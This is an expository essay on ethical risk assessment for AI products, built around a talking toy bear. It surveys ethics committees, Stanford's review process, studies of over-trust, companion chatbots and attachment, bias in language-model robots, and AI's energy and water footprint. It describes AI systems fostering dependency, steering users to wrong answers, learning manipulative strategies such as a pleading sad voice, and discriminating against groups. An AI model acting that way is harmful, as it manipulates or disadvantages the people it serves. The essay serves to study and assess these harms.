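The herbal medicine study prompted 130 different concerns. Only eight came up in more than half the committees, and no committee raised more than 37. Many were minor points about the wording of information sheets, so a committee that raised few concerns did not necessarily miss something serious. The first two exercises also exaggerate the disagreement over verdicts, because the committees could not question the researchers, whose answers might have turned some refusals into approvals. The committees reviewing the transfusion trial could question the researchers, and the remaining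 disagreement was over a matter of principle. All three committees that refused thought it wrong to enrol babies automatically unless their parents opted out.

Committees in different countries disagree too. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* follows an observational study of brain injury. Eight countries approved it in the first round, six needed one more round and four needed two. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that hospitals in three countries received conflicting decisions on a study of the genetics of sepsis, and that a fourth country did not let any of its citizens take part.

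Researchers know much less about whether committees prevent harm. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, 61 papers (31%) dealt with variation between committees. Testing protection directly would require a comparison group in unreviewed studies, which *Institutional Review Board Assessment* describes as impossible or very difficult. Ethical risk assessment therefore cannot treat these committees as a proven model. The English results also suggest that a company should not rely on a single panel, since a second one would probably raise different concerns.

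### What falls outside the remit

Even committees that always agreed would miss many of the hazards in BS 8611, because their rules limit what they consider. Under section 46.111 of the US regulations, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board that reviews the bear study can ask whether forty children will be upset when the researchers take the bear away, but it is not supposed to ask whether the findings will help companies sell simulated affection to millions of others.

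The rule is also lopsided because it lets a board consider the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, but not the later harm from using that knowledge.

Much AI research never goes before an ethics board. The Common Rule protects a "human subject", meaning a living person whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that the board at their university, Stanford, does not count a project as human subjects research if it studies an algorithm rather than human behaviour. The algorithm may later help to decide who gets a loan, but the loan applicants were not subjects of the research.

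Bystanders are weakly protected even when a board reviews the study. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from the committee that advises the US health secretary on these matters, finds that the regulations largely leave out people who face risks from a study without being its subjects. These people, who have not given consent, include passers-by recorded by a wearable sensor and the sexual partners of people who overestimate the protection from an experimental HIV treatment. Many boards consider them anyway. SACHRP recommends that all boards do so when the risk exceeds that of everyday life, but would leave some of the work to other bodies, such as those in charge of infection control. The US government has already accepted some responsibility for harm to non-subjects by paying reparations to infected partners and children of the men in the Tuskegee syphilis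 study.

Most commercial products do not get reviewed, for two further reasons. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, and it defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A toymaker that pays for its own study of whether children like its bear normally meets neither condition. Selling the bear to a million families is not research under this definition, although it exposes far more children to the bear's hazards than any laboratory study would.

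### Stanford's wider review

Some research organisations have tried to fill these gaps. According to *Human participants in AI research* (2023), Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013 and Google DeepMind set up a review committee in 2019. AI conferences have also begun to check papers for ethical problems. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and that the chairs of ICLR, another conference, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. But conferences review papers only after the work is finished. Bernstein and colleagues wanted researchers to think about social harm while they could still change the design.

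Bernstein and colleagues' answer is the Ethics and Society Review, which Stanford introduced in 2020. It depends on control of money, because anyone who applies for a grant from the university's institute for AI research must also submit a statement of a page or more. The statement must describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It must also set out principles for reducing those risks and show how the project will apply the principles. Bernstein and colleagues added this second requirement after early applicants named a risk and then explained why it was unlikely.

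The institute selects the proposals it would like to fund. At least two academics then read each one, usually one from the project's field and one from a contrasting field such as history or philosophy. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply. The institute releases no money until the process is complete, but it makes the final funding decision.

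In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It required a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and it eventually supported every proposal. Researchers on one large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers, and that software rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the tutors for use with a teacher in the room and to testing them with different groups of pupils.

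The panel accepted a weaker remedy for a project on detecting stress at work. The researchers recognised that employers or repressive governments could use the technology for surveillance, and they eventually promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper they published. This remedy is weaker because an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore the papers.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said that the review had influenced their design. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could point to a specific change. In one substantial case, a team studying buildings and well-being considered making privacy its main research question. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand and that a few had applied partly because of the review. The panel's comments are firmer evidence because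 they don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. On 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned, which is a reason not to rely entirely on the people proposing a project to list its dangers.

By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation from scholars at the institute and the review. The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). One team wanted to build a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the form helped the team realise that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were inadequate. The researchers consulted policymakers and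 industry, found the existing guidance inadequate too, and returned to the panel, which began to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

When no feasible measure is good enough, the panel explains its view to the researchers and informs the funder. The 2024 submission does not report how often this has happened, and it gives no evidence on whether the projects later caused less harm. It is therefore hard to tell how much the review restrains researchers who do not want advice.

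### The European Commission's 2026 note

Interviewees in the Stanford study most often complained that the form was too open-ended. One engineer said it essentially asked applicants what was wrong with their own project, and would have preferred specific questions, such as whether the system discriminates on a protected characteristic. A medical researcher wanted more help judging whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

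A European procedure provides more structure by starting from legal rights. Projects funded by Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research funding programme, already go through an ethics review, but it has not traditionally focused on fundamental rights. In May 2026 the European Commission published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero that adds a study of how a system could affect rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Mantelero (2026) treats the ethical and rights assessments as complementary. The ethical assessment considers whether a system fits the values of the communities where people will use it, and the rights assessment considers those people's legal rights.

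The procedure has two main stages. Researchers first plan the assessment, define its scope and identify the risks, and then analyse and manage those risks. The note includes one questionnaire for researchers designing a project and another for the reviewers who assess it. Bernabe and colleagues recommended a similar division of labour, in which the people who know the system analyse it and outsiders evaluate the result. The note also discusses the participation of affected people, and includes an annex of possible effects on rights and a worked case.

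One of Mantelero's examples, an educational companion robot, is similar to the talking bear. The robot may convey values to the children it talks to, which could affect their freedom of thought, conscience and religion, as well as cultural and linguistic diversity. An assessor who looked only for distress or lost privacy could easily miss this, because a child who picks up opinions from a robot may be content.

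The note is non-binding advice, though Mantelero has aligned the method with the EU's AI Act. It also warns that following the advice does not guarantee the outcome of an ethics review, and that reviewers may treat two similar projects differently. This warning is realistic, given the English results. Like Stanford's review, the procedure applies only to people seeking research funding, so a company building a companion robot with private investment has no reason to fill in either questionnaire.

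### What product developers can borrow

A company could adopt much of the committee model without any change in the law. The most useful part is the rule about refusal, under which executives could still cancel a product the panel had approved but could not launch one it had rejected. An ethical objection could then stop a launch even shortly before a deadline. In the launch-driven companies that Rismani and colleagues' interviewees described, a panel without this power would probably lose most arguments.

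Independence is also fairly easy to copy, because the Common Rule requires little of it. Four members of a five-person board can work for the university whose research they review. A toymaker could match that by appointing one outsider to its panel and excluding anyone whose bonus depends on sales of the bear. It could also require the panel's approval for major changes, which matters more for a talking toy than for most research because the company can replace the chatbot overnight in every bear it has sold.

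The extra protection for vulnerable people should carry over too, and it should be stronger, because researchers can screen out a child who might become too attached, while a shop sells the bear to anyone. The panel would therefore need a member who knows how young children behave, and the company would have to design for the most susceptible child likely to own the bear.

Individual consent is much harder to carry over from research to products. A parent who buys the bear can agree to its recording her own child, if the company explains this as clearly as a researcher would have to, but she cannot agree for a friend who comes to play and is also recorded. The company doesn't know the friend exists, and because the friend never enrolled, she has no way to withdraw. Pedestrians are in the same position with robotaxis.

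SACHRP faced this difficulty with research bystanders and did not require their consent. It suggests that boards consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly the study would cause it. Boards should then try to reduce the risk, and may decide whether it is practical to inform the people affected. The company could build the bear to immediately delete speech from any voice it does not recognise, which would protect the visiting friend even if her parents never learned that the bear was listening.

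## Which psychological and social harms do intelligent systems add?

Ordinary machines can cause psychological harm too. According to BS 8611, most physical hazards also cause fear and stress, so a guard on a saw can reduce the operator's anxiety as well as protect her from injury. But the talking bear could be physically safe and still mislead a child, pass on her secrets or keep her from her friends. Researchers have paid less attention to hazards of this kind. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety.

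### Features that create ethical hazards

Intelligent systems seem to have minds, and many keep learning after they are sold. Their decisions are hard to explain, they collect data about people, and units that run the same software share the same flaws.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace several ethical hazards to machine learning: old prejudices in the training data, the opacity of very complex models, and the misuse of personal data. They add that autonomous systems replace people whose judgement used to be the main protection when something went wrong. A father reading his daughter a frightening story can stop when her face changes, but a robot bear reading the same story may have no way to notice her reaction and stop.

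Opaque systems are harder to assess. BS 8611 warns that autonomous systems are prone to do the unexpected, so an assessor must consider why a system made a decision as well as what it did. Even the developer of a large neural network may be unable to explain its decisions.

BS 8611 divides robot learning into three classes: environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. The bear might learn to recognise the rooms of a house (environmental), to understand one child's speech better (performance enhancement), or to keep her talking by using a sad voice (strategy). Strategic learning would worry an assessor most, because the bear would have acquired a way of influencing the child that nobody had assessed.

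The guide advises keeping such changes identifiable in each robot. A manufacturer could do this by recording what each bear has learned and comparing it with the original version. The advice suits robots that learn separately, but it helps less when a company updates one chatbot that speaks through every bear, because all the bears then change in the same way at once.

The guide's benchmark, a human operator, is also a weaker safeguard when a system is copied. A receptionist who distrusts disabled visitors affects one building, but software with the same prejudice could be used in ten thousand. It could meet the benchmark at every desk and still leave disabled visitors with no fairer receptionist to turn to.

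### Over-trust

Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its abilities justify. The best-known experiment on it is a mock fire, described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first entered the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, and the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in by.

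All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it make mistakes. In smaller follow-up trials, volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggest that time pressure led people to treat the robot as an authority figure. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm, which would make their decision to follow the robot more reasonable than it appears.

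In a later experiment on such trust, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images and asked them to remember whether a target bore an enemy or a civilian symbol. A humanoid robot, which had told them it was fallible, then agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance. They were most likely to change their answer when they had initially been unsure.

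The robot was as persuasive on a screen as in the room. This undermines the 2016 guide's decision to leave out software without a body, at least where over-trust is concerned. However, the task was deliberately hard and participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was worthless.

Explanations may not help much. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot tells its user to take her medicine at 4 pm, although she remembers the time as 5 pm. Asked to put themselves in her place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose hers. A more open version of the robot, which explained itself and showed its records, made no significant difference to the choice, but it did change whom people blamed. Half of those who saw the less open robot thought the user had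 made a mistake, compared with 22% of those who saw the more open one, who more often suspected that somebody else had altered the schedule. But participants weren't told which time was correct, and it can be sensible to trust a written schedule over a memory.

Chatbots produce similar results. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an AI assistant secretly instructed to give either right or wrong answers. Press accounts differ on how often people accepted the wrong ones. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives 80%, while *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives 73.2%. Nave explains in Wharton Executive Education (2026) that someone using a calculator remains in charge of the reasoning, whereas in cognitive surrender a person adopts the machine's decision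 as their own without noticing.

Expertise does not reliably protect people either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice had none.

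People are warier of moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. People cannot always report what influenced them, but the contrast with the other experiments suggests that an assessor should examine over-trust separately for each thing a system does. For example, a parent might ignore the bear's advice on discipline but still believe its report that her daughter is asleep.

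### Deception and attachment

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that it is unethical to substitute a simulation for genuine company. On this view, someone who takes comfort in a robot's affection is mistaken in believing that the affection is real. They also predicted that, because money for care is short, robots would leave older people with less human contact. Amanda and Noel Sharkey later raised similar worries about deception, infantilisation and loss of human contact, but concluded that robots introduced with care could improve older people's lives and help them to socialise.

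Trials can test whether people become attached to simulated affection and whether it does them any good, but they cannot settle whether it is wrong in itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of one language model to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and expressed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to a model only once.

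On scales of 0 to 100, people who used the warm versions scored 6 points higher than those who used the cold versions for sadness when conversations ended, and 11 points higher for the impression that AI is conscious. Their emotional and social health was no better. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

Some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discuss emotional topics. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level. The researchers suspect this is because developers tune models using people's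 reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most attractive.

Most participants still believed that AI is not really conscious, so attachment does not depend on deception. A label reading "I am a machine" could correct a false belief without preventing grief. An assessor who lists deception and attachment as one hazard may choose a remedy that addresses only one of them.

A more human interface does not always create more dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Among people who spent the same amount of time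 with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed.

Those advantages shrank with heavy use. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it, so growing loneliness could have caused the longer conversations. They also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the results are weak evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

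### Do companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. Companions that made people feel heard were especially effective.

Longer studies have been less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which some students had a human partner. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a chatbot with word games, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the outcome. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again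 about a year later.

| Source | People and duration | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Several experiments, the longest lasting a week | Talking to a person, watching videos or doing nothing | The companion reduced loneliness |
| UBC News | 296 new university students, two weeks | Texting an unfamiliar student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
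| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people, three weeks | Word games | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Loneliness fell slightly overall, but heavier users ended lonelier |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, four weeks | Colder versions of the same model | Warmth had no effect on emotional or social health |
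| Zhang and colleagues | 439 users, about 12 months | None | Sustained social use went with lower well-being |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the studies' timing and comparison groups. A chat can improve someone's mood every evening without changing how many friends she has. The students who talked to the chatbot reported less negative mood than those who kept a journal, but according to 404 Media their loneliness fell by only about 2%, the same as with the journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks it did little to reduce loneliness because students could not give anything back to it.

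The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than the evidence that companions bring no lasting benefit. In the Character.AI study, people who used chatbots more for company spent less time with others in person, which largely accounted for their lower well-being. This fits the Sparrows' prediction. But Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so they could not tell which changed first. The effects were small, and almost two-thirds of the original 1,182 participants did not complete the second survey. Fears of addiction also need some qualification, because the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion.

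Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the student study, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that companions might help someone more isolated, such as an elderly adult. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that effects vary with age, attachment style and pattern of use. An assessor therefore has to ask what the user would otherwise be doing. An hour with the bear could replace an hour with friends for one child and an hour alone for another. None of these trials tested a toy on young children.

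### Discrimination

A robot can discriminate if the model that plans its actions has learned prejudices from its training data. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with SayCan, a method in which a language model estimates how well each action on a fixed list suits the situation. In one task, a factory robot had to decide whether to place low, medium or high trust in a co-worker. The researchers changed only the description of the co-worker, covering gender, race, nationality, religion, disability and age.

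GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, assigned low trust to people described as blind, paralysed, "mute" or "gypsy". Mistral 7B, a small open model, selected disgust as the robot's expression on seeing a Muslim or Jewish person, among others. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty office for a "gypsy" occupant but not for a Romani one, although both words refer to the same people. In a rescue task, both models gave low priority to white and able-bodied people, so the bias did not always run against minorities.

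These models are now old, and the tests involved no physical robot. The researchers also deliberately gave the models the personal descriptions, to see what would happen if a designer allowed this. The results therefore show how discrimination could enter a robot's behaviour, but not how often current products discriminate. An assessor can still check whether such descriptions reach a robot's model, since the robot could pick them up from conversation or infer them from camera images.

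Companies may each assume that another has checked a system for bias. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Widder and Nafus, who found that AI model developers and application developers tend to leave fairness to each other. People can also absorb a system's bias. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

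### Privacy, skill and employment

A companion can prompt users to disclose information that nobody would otherwise have recorded. In the British trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their ratings for the other signs of attachment. Warmth raised this comfort rating by about 2 points and emotional conversation raised it by nearly 7. The gap in the rating between emotional and political conversations more than doubled over the month. These figures measure willingness to confide, which leads to a loss of privacy only when the information goes somewhere the user did not expect. But they show that a manufacturer who makes a companion more likeable may also increase the amount of sensitive data at risk.

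Azeem and colleagues cite work by Winkle and Mulvihill on how an abusive partner could use a household robot to watch or intimidate someone. Because the robot would be obeying an authorised user, a security check that covered only outsiders would miss this abuse.

People lose skills when they stop practising them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for other examinations. The share in which the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than the introduction of AI may have caused the drop. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Wright showing that robots meant to reduce the workload in elder care gave staff more work and reduced their skills. Deskilling also makes over-trust more dangerous, because a doctor who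 has lost a skill is less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

Economists usually study job losses across whole labour markets. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that each additional industrial robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. The early evidence on generative AI conflicts. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. A manufacturer cannot use either result to work out how many jobs a particular machine will remove.

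### Harm to users, groups and society

The same hazard can harm individual users, groups or society as a whole. For example, a child may grieve for her robot bear. The bear may understand other children better than those with speech impairments. Millions of children may also grow up expecting friends who never disagree.

Researchers can study harm to users by randomly giving some people the product and others something else. Harm to a group may not be visible in any one person's experience, but a developer can look for it by changing how the user is described and comparing the results, as Azeem and colleagues did. Harm to a group is also easy to miss in an average. Porter and colleagues warn that a system may benefit people overall while vulnerable users bear a disproportionate share of the risk.

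Harm to society is the hardest to attribute to one product, partly because comparison groups are difficult to find. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The other quarter still have classmates who use them, so their social lives may have changed too. Many products also have similar effects. In the British trial, using a warm model for a month increased people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points. If public opinion shifted by that much, nobody could work out how much of the change came from one company's chatbot rather than from its rivals' chatbots, films or the news.

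Withdrawing a single product might make little difference, because its customers could buy another. Each manufacturer could then truthfully claim that its contribution was negligible, even if the combined harm was large. An assessor can avoid this problem by rating the practice instead of the product, for example by considering what would happen if every talking toy pleaded with children to keep playing. This gives a better idea of the combined harm, but it doesn't settle how much of that harm each manufacturer is responsible for.

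## How are environmental harms assessed?

Most environmental harms are almost certain to occur, so an assessor mainly needs to estimate their size. For example, a talking toy bear will certainly use metal, plastic and electricity, though it may never deceive a child. Engineers estimate these harms with life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's effects on the environment from mining its raw materials to disposing of it. An ordinary risk table is better suited to the few environmental hazards that depend on chance, such as a discarded battery catching fire in a rubbish lorry.

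### The four steps

The general method comes from two ISO standards, 14040 and 14044. For the bear, it would go as follows:

1. The assessors choose a unit of comparison and decide what to count. "One bear" is a poor unit, because a bear that lasts five years provides more play than one that breaks after a year. "A year of play with a talking bear" is fairer.
2. They list the materials and energy that the unit requires, including mining, the factory, shipping, charging, the data centre that runs the chatbot, and disposal.
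3. They convert the list into impacts. Methane and other greenhouse gases become an equivalent weight of carbon dioxide (CO₂e), usually according to how much they warm the planet over 100 years.
4. They interpret the result by finding which stages matter most and whether the answer would change under other reasonable assumptions.

The third step can reverse the impression the raw list gives. Assessors often express metal depletion as an equivalent weight of antimony, a scarce element. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) counts a kilogram of gold as 2.35 kilograms of antimony and a kilogram of copper as 0.000000161 kilograms. A hundredth of a gram of gold on the bear's electrical contacts would therefore count over a thousand times as much as 100 grams of copper wiring.

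Assessors also need to measure more than one kind of impact, because reducing one can increase another. For example, data centres often cool their machines by evaporating water, which saves electricity, so a company could cut its carbon emissions by using more of a dry region's water. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) notes that some studies of AI hardware cover only greenhouse gases, while one covers sixteen categories of impact.

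### The bear's hardware

The toy bear contains motors, cameras, circuit boards and a battery. Most of their environmental impact occurs before the bear is first used, so the best way to reduce it is usually to make the bear last longer. If the bear works for four years instead of two, the impact of manufacturing it is halved for each year of use. The battery is likely to wear out first, and if it can't be replaced, the bear may be thrown away while its other parts still work.

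Software can also end a product's life. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) blames bloated software for making hardware obsolete too early. If the manufacturer of a cloud-based toy bear stops paying for the chatbot, every bear will stop talking on the same day. An assessor should therefore ask how long the company will keep the service running and what the bear can still do without it.

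Replacing old equipment sometimes helps the environment. For data centres, researchers have calculated break-even points at which a new chip has saved enough electricity to make up for the emissions from manufacturing it. A new bear would rarely reach such a point, because the bear does little computing itself and a newer model could save little electricity.

At the end of its life, the bear becomes electronic waste. According to the United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024*, the world produced 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022, less than a quarter of which was documented as collected and recycled. A soft toy is probably less likely to be recycled than a laptop, since a parent clearing out a cupboard may not think of it as electronic.

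### The computing

Each time the child speaks, a data centre does most of the computing. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity used by Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 0.14 of that, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02, as did overheads such as cooling.

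Energy estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, their estimate fell to 0.10 watt-hours. Two outside benchmarks of one open model differed by a factor of six. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt but did not explain what it covered.

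Mistral, a French developer, published a life cycle assessment of its model Large 2 in July 2025. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with support from ADEME, France's agency for ecological transition, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The last two rows of the table apply each company's figures to a bear that makes 30 requests a day.

| | Google: median Gemini text prompt | Mistral: 400-token reply (roughly 300 words) |
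|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.03 g CO₂e | 1.14 g CO₂e |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Metals and minerals | Not given | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |
| Credit for buying clean electricity | Yes | No |
| Greenhouse gases, one bear for a year | 0.33 kg CO₂e | 12.5 kg CO₂e |
| Water, one bear for a year | 2.8 litres | 493 litres |

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, partly because Google credits itself with the clean power it buys, which reduces its reported emissions from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. Without that credit, a Gemini prompt would come to about 0.09 grams, still only a twelfth of Mistral's figure. The rest of the difference could reflect the length of the replies, the size of the models, the efficiency of the data centres or what each company counted. No one can separate these causes using the published figures, so it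 would be unfair to conclude that Mistral's model pollutes 38 times as much.

Estimates of water use differ even more. Google estimates water use by multiplying its machines' energy use by the water its data centres consume per kilowatt-hour. This excludes the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

### A million bears

At 0.24 watt-hours per request, a robot bear that makes 30 requests a day uses about 2.6 kilowatt-hours a year, as much as a 100-watt television uses in 26 hours. A million bears would use about 2.6 gigawatt-hours a year.

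This is probably an underestimate for a talking toy. The Gemini figure covers text prompts, but the bear must also turn speech into text, and the company may run that step in the cloud too. The figure is also a median, which Elsworth and colleagues chose because a minority of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. A median is sensible for describing a typical prompt, but a total depends on the average, so multiplying the median by the number of requests largely leaves out the energy-intensive ones.

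However, the figure dates from May 2025, and the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency. The same report finds that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks, in which the AI works through many steps by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. If an update gave the bear a model that used 100 times as much energy per request, each bear would need about 263 kilowatt-hours a year.

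To compare the toy's conversation with its manufacture, an assessor can start with one component, the storage. *EcoServe* (2025) estimates that making solid-state storage for servers emits about 0.11 kilograms of CO₂e per gigabyte. Under the rough assumption that the same rate holds for a toy, 8 gigabytes would account for 0.88 kilograms. The bear would have to talk for more than two and a half years to cause the same emissions by Google's figures, or 26 days by Mistral's.

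Suppose, for illustration, that making the whole bear emitted 10 kilograms. The conversation would take 30 years to emit as much on Google's figures and less than ten months on Mistral's. The designer should concentrate on materials and durability if Google's figures apply, but the choice of chatbot matters more if Mistral's do. An assessor therefore needs figures from the company that will run the chatbot.

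### Dividing up the training

None of this includes training, the computing that creates the model, which Elsworth and colleagues left to future work. Mistral's total for Large 2 was 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and metal depletion equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony. Mistral lists this as the footprint of training, but ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* explains that it also covers 18 months of use. That period is puzzling because the total runs to January 2025 and Mistral released Large 2 only in July 2024. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the total comes from training alone.

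Even with a precise figure, somebody would have to decide what share to assign to the bear, since thousands of other products may use the same model. Dividing the figure by requests seems the most natural method. If a million bears made 1% of all requests to Large 2, their share would be 1% of the 20,400 tonnes, or about 0.2 kilograms per bear. Dividing by revenue would give a different answer, because a toymaker and a bank may pay different prices for the same computing.

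For an ethical assessment, it is better to divide the environmental impact of training a model among its customers by use, because the shares at least add up to the whole. The toymaker might argue instead that the bear's share is zero because the developer would have trained the model anyway. This is reasonable for estimating what would change if the company cancelled the bear. But if every customer made the same argument, nobody would count the training, even though the developer trained the model to sell it to them.

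A team that divides the impact of training by use before a model's launch must still guess how long the developer will keep the model in service, because each request's share shrinks as people use the model more. Mistral wants developers to track how much of a model's life cycle impact comes from use, partly to check that they have not wasted the training. It proposes that reporting this ratio should be optional, whereas disclosing the impact of training and of each reply could become compulsory.

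### Missing data from suppliers

Mistral had to approximate the impact of manufacturing its AI chips, a significant part of the total, because no reliable inventory of their materials and energy existed. Google designs its own chips and has better information. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) assessed five of them from raw materials to disposal, and was the first study to publish the manufacturing emissions of an AI chip. It found that the newer TPU v6e produced a third of the emissions of the older TPU v4i for the same amount of computing.

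*EcoServe* attributes more than half of the manufacturing emissions of AI servers to the host system around the AI chips, mainly its memory, storage and main circuit board. A toymaker that rents a chatbot has to ask the developer for emissions figures, and the developer may have to ask the chip manufacturer. If neither provides them, the toymaker should give a range and explain the assumptions behind it.

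### Why efficiency has not reduced the total

Between May 2024 and May 2025, Google cut the energy for its median prompt by a factor of 33. The Decoder objects that the small figure per prompt draws attention away from the billions of prompts people send every day. Google's own figures support the objection. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 and its water consumption by 34%, to 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion litres). Its greenhouse gas emissions rose by 18%, largely because of chip and server manufacturing. Emissions from electricity fell by 3%, so an assessment that counted only these emissions would have missed the main source of growth.

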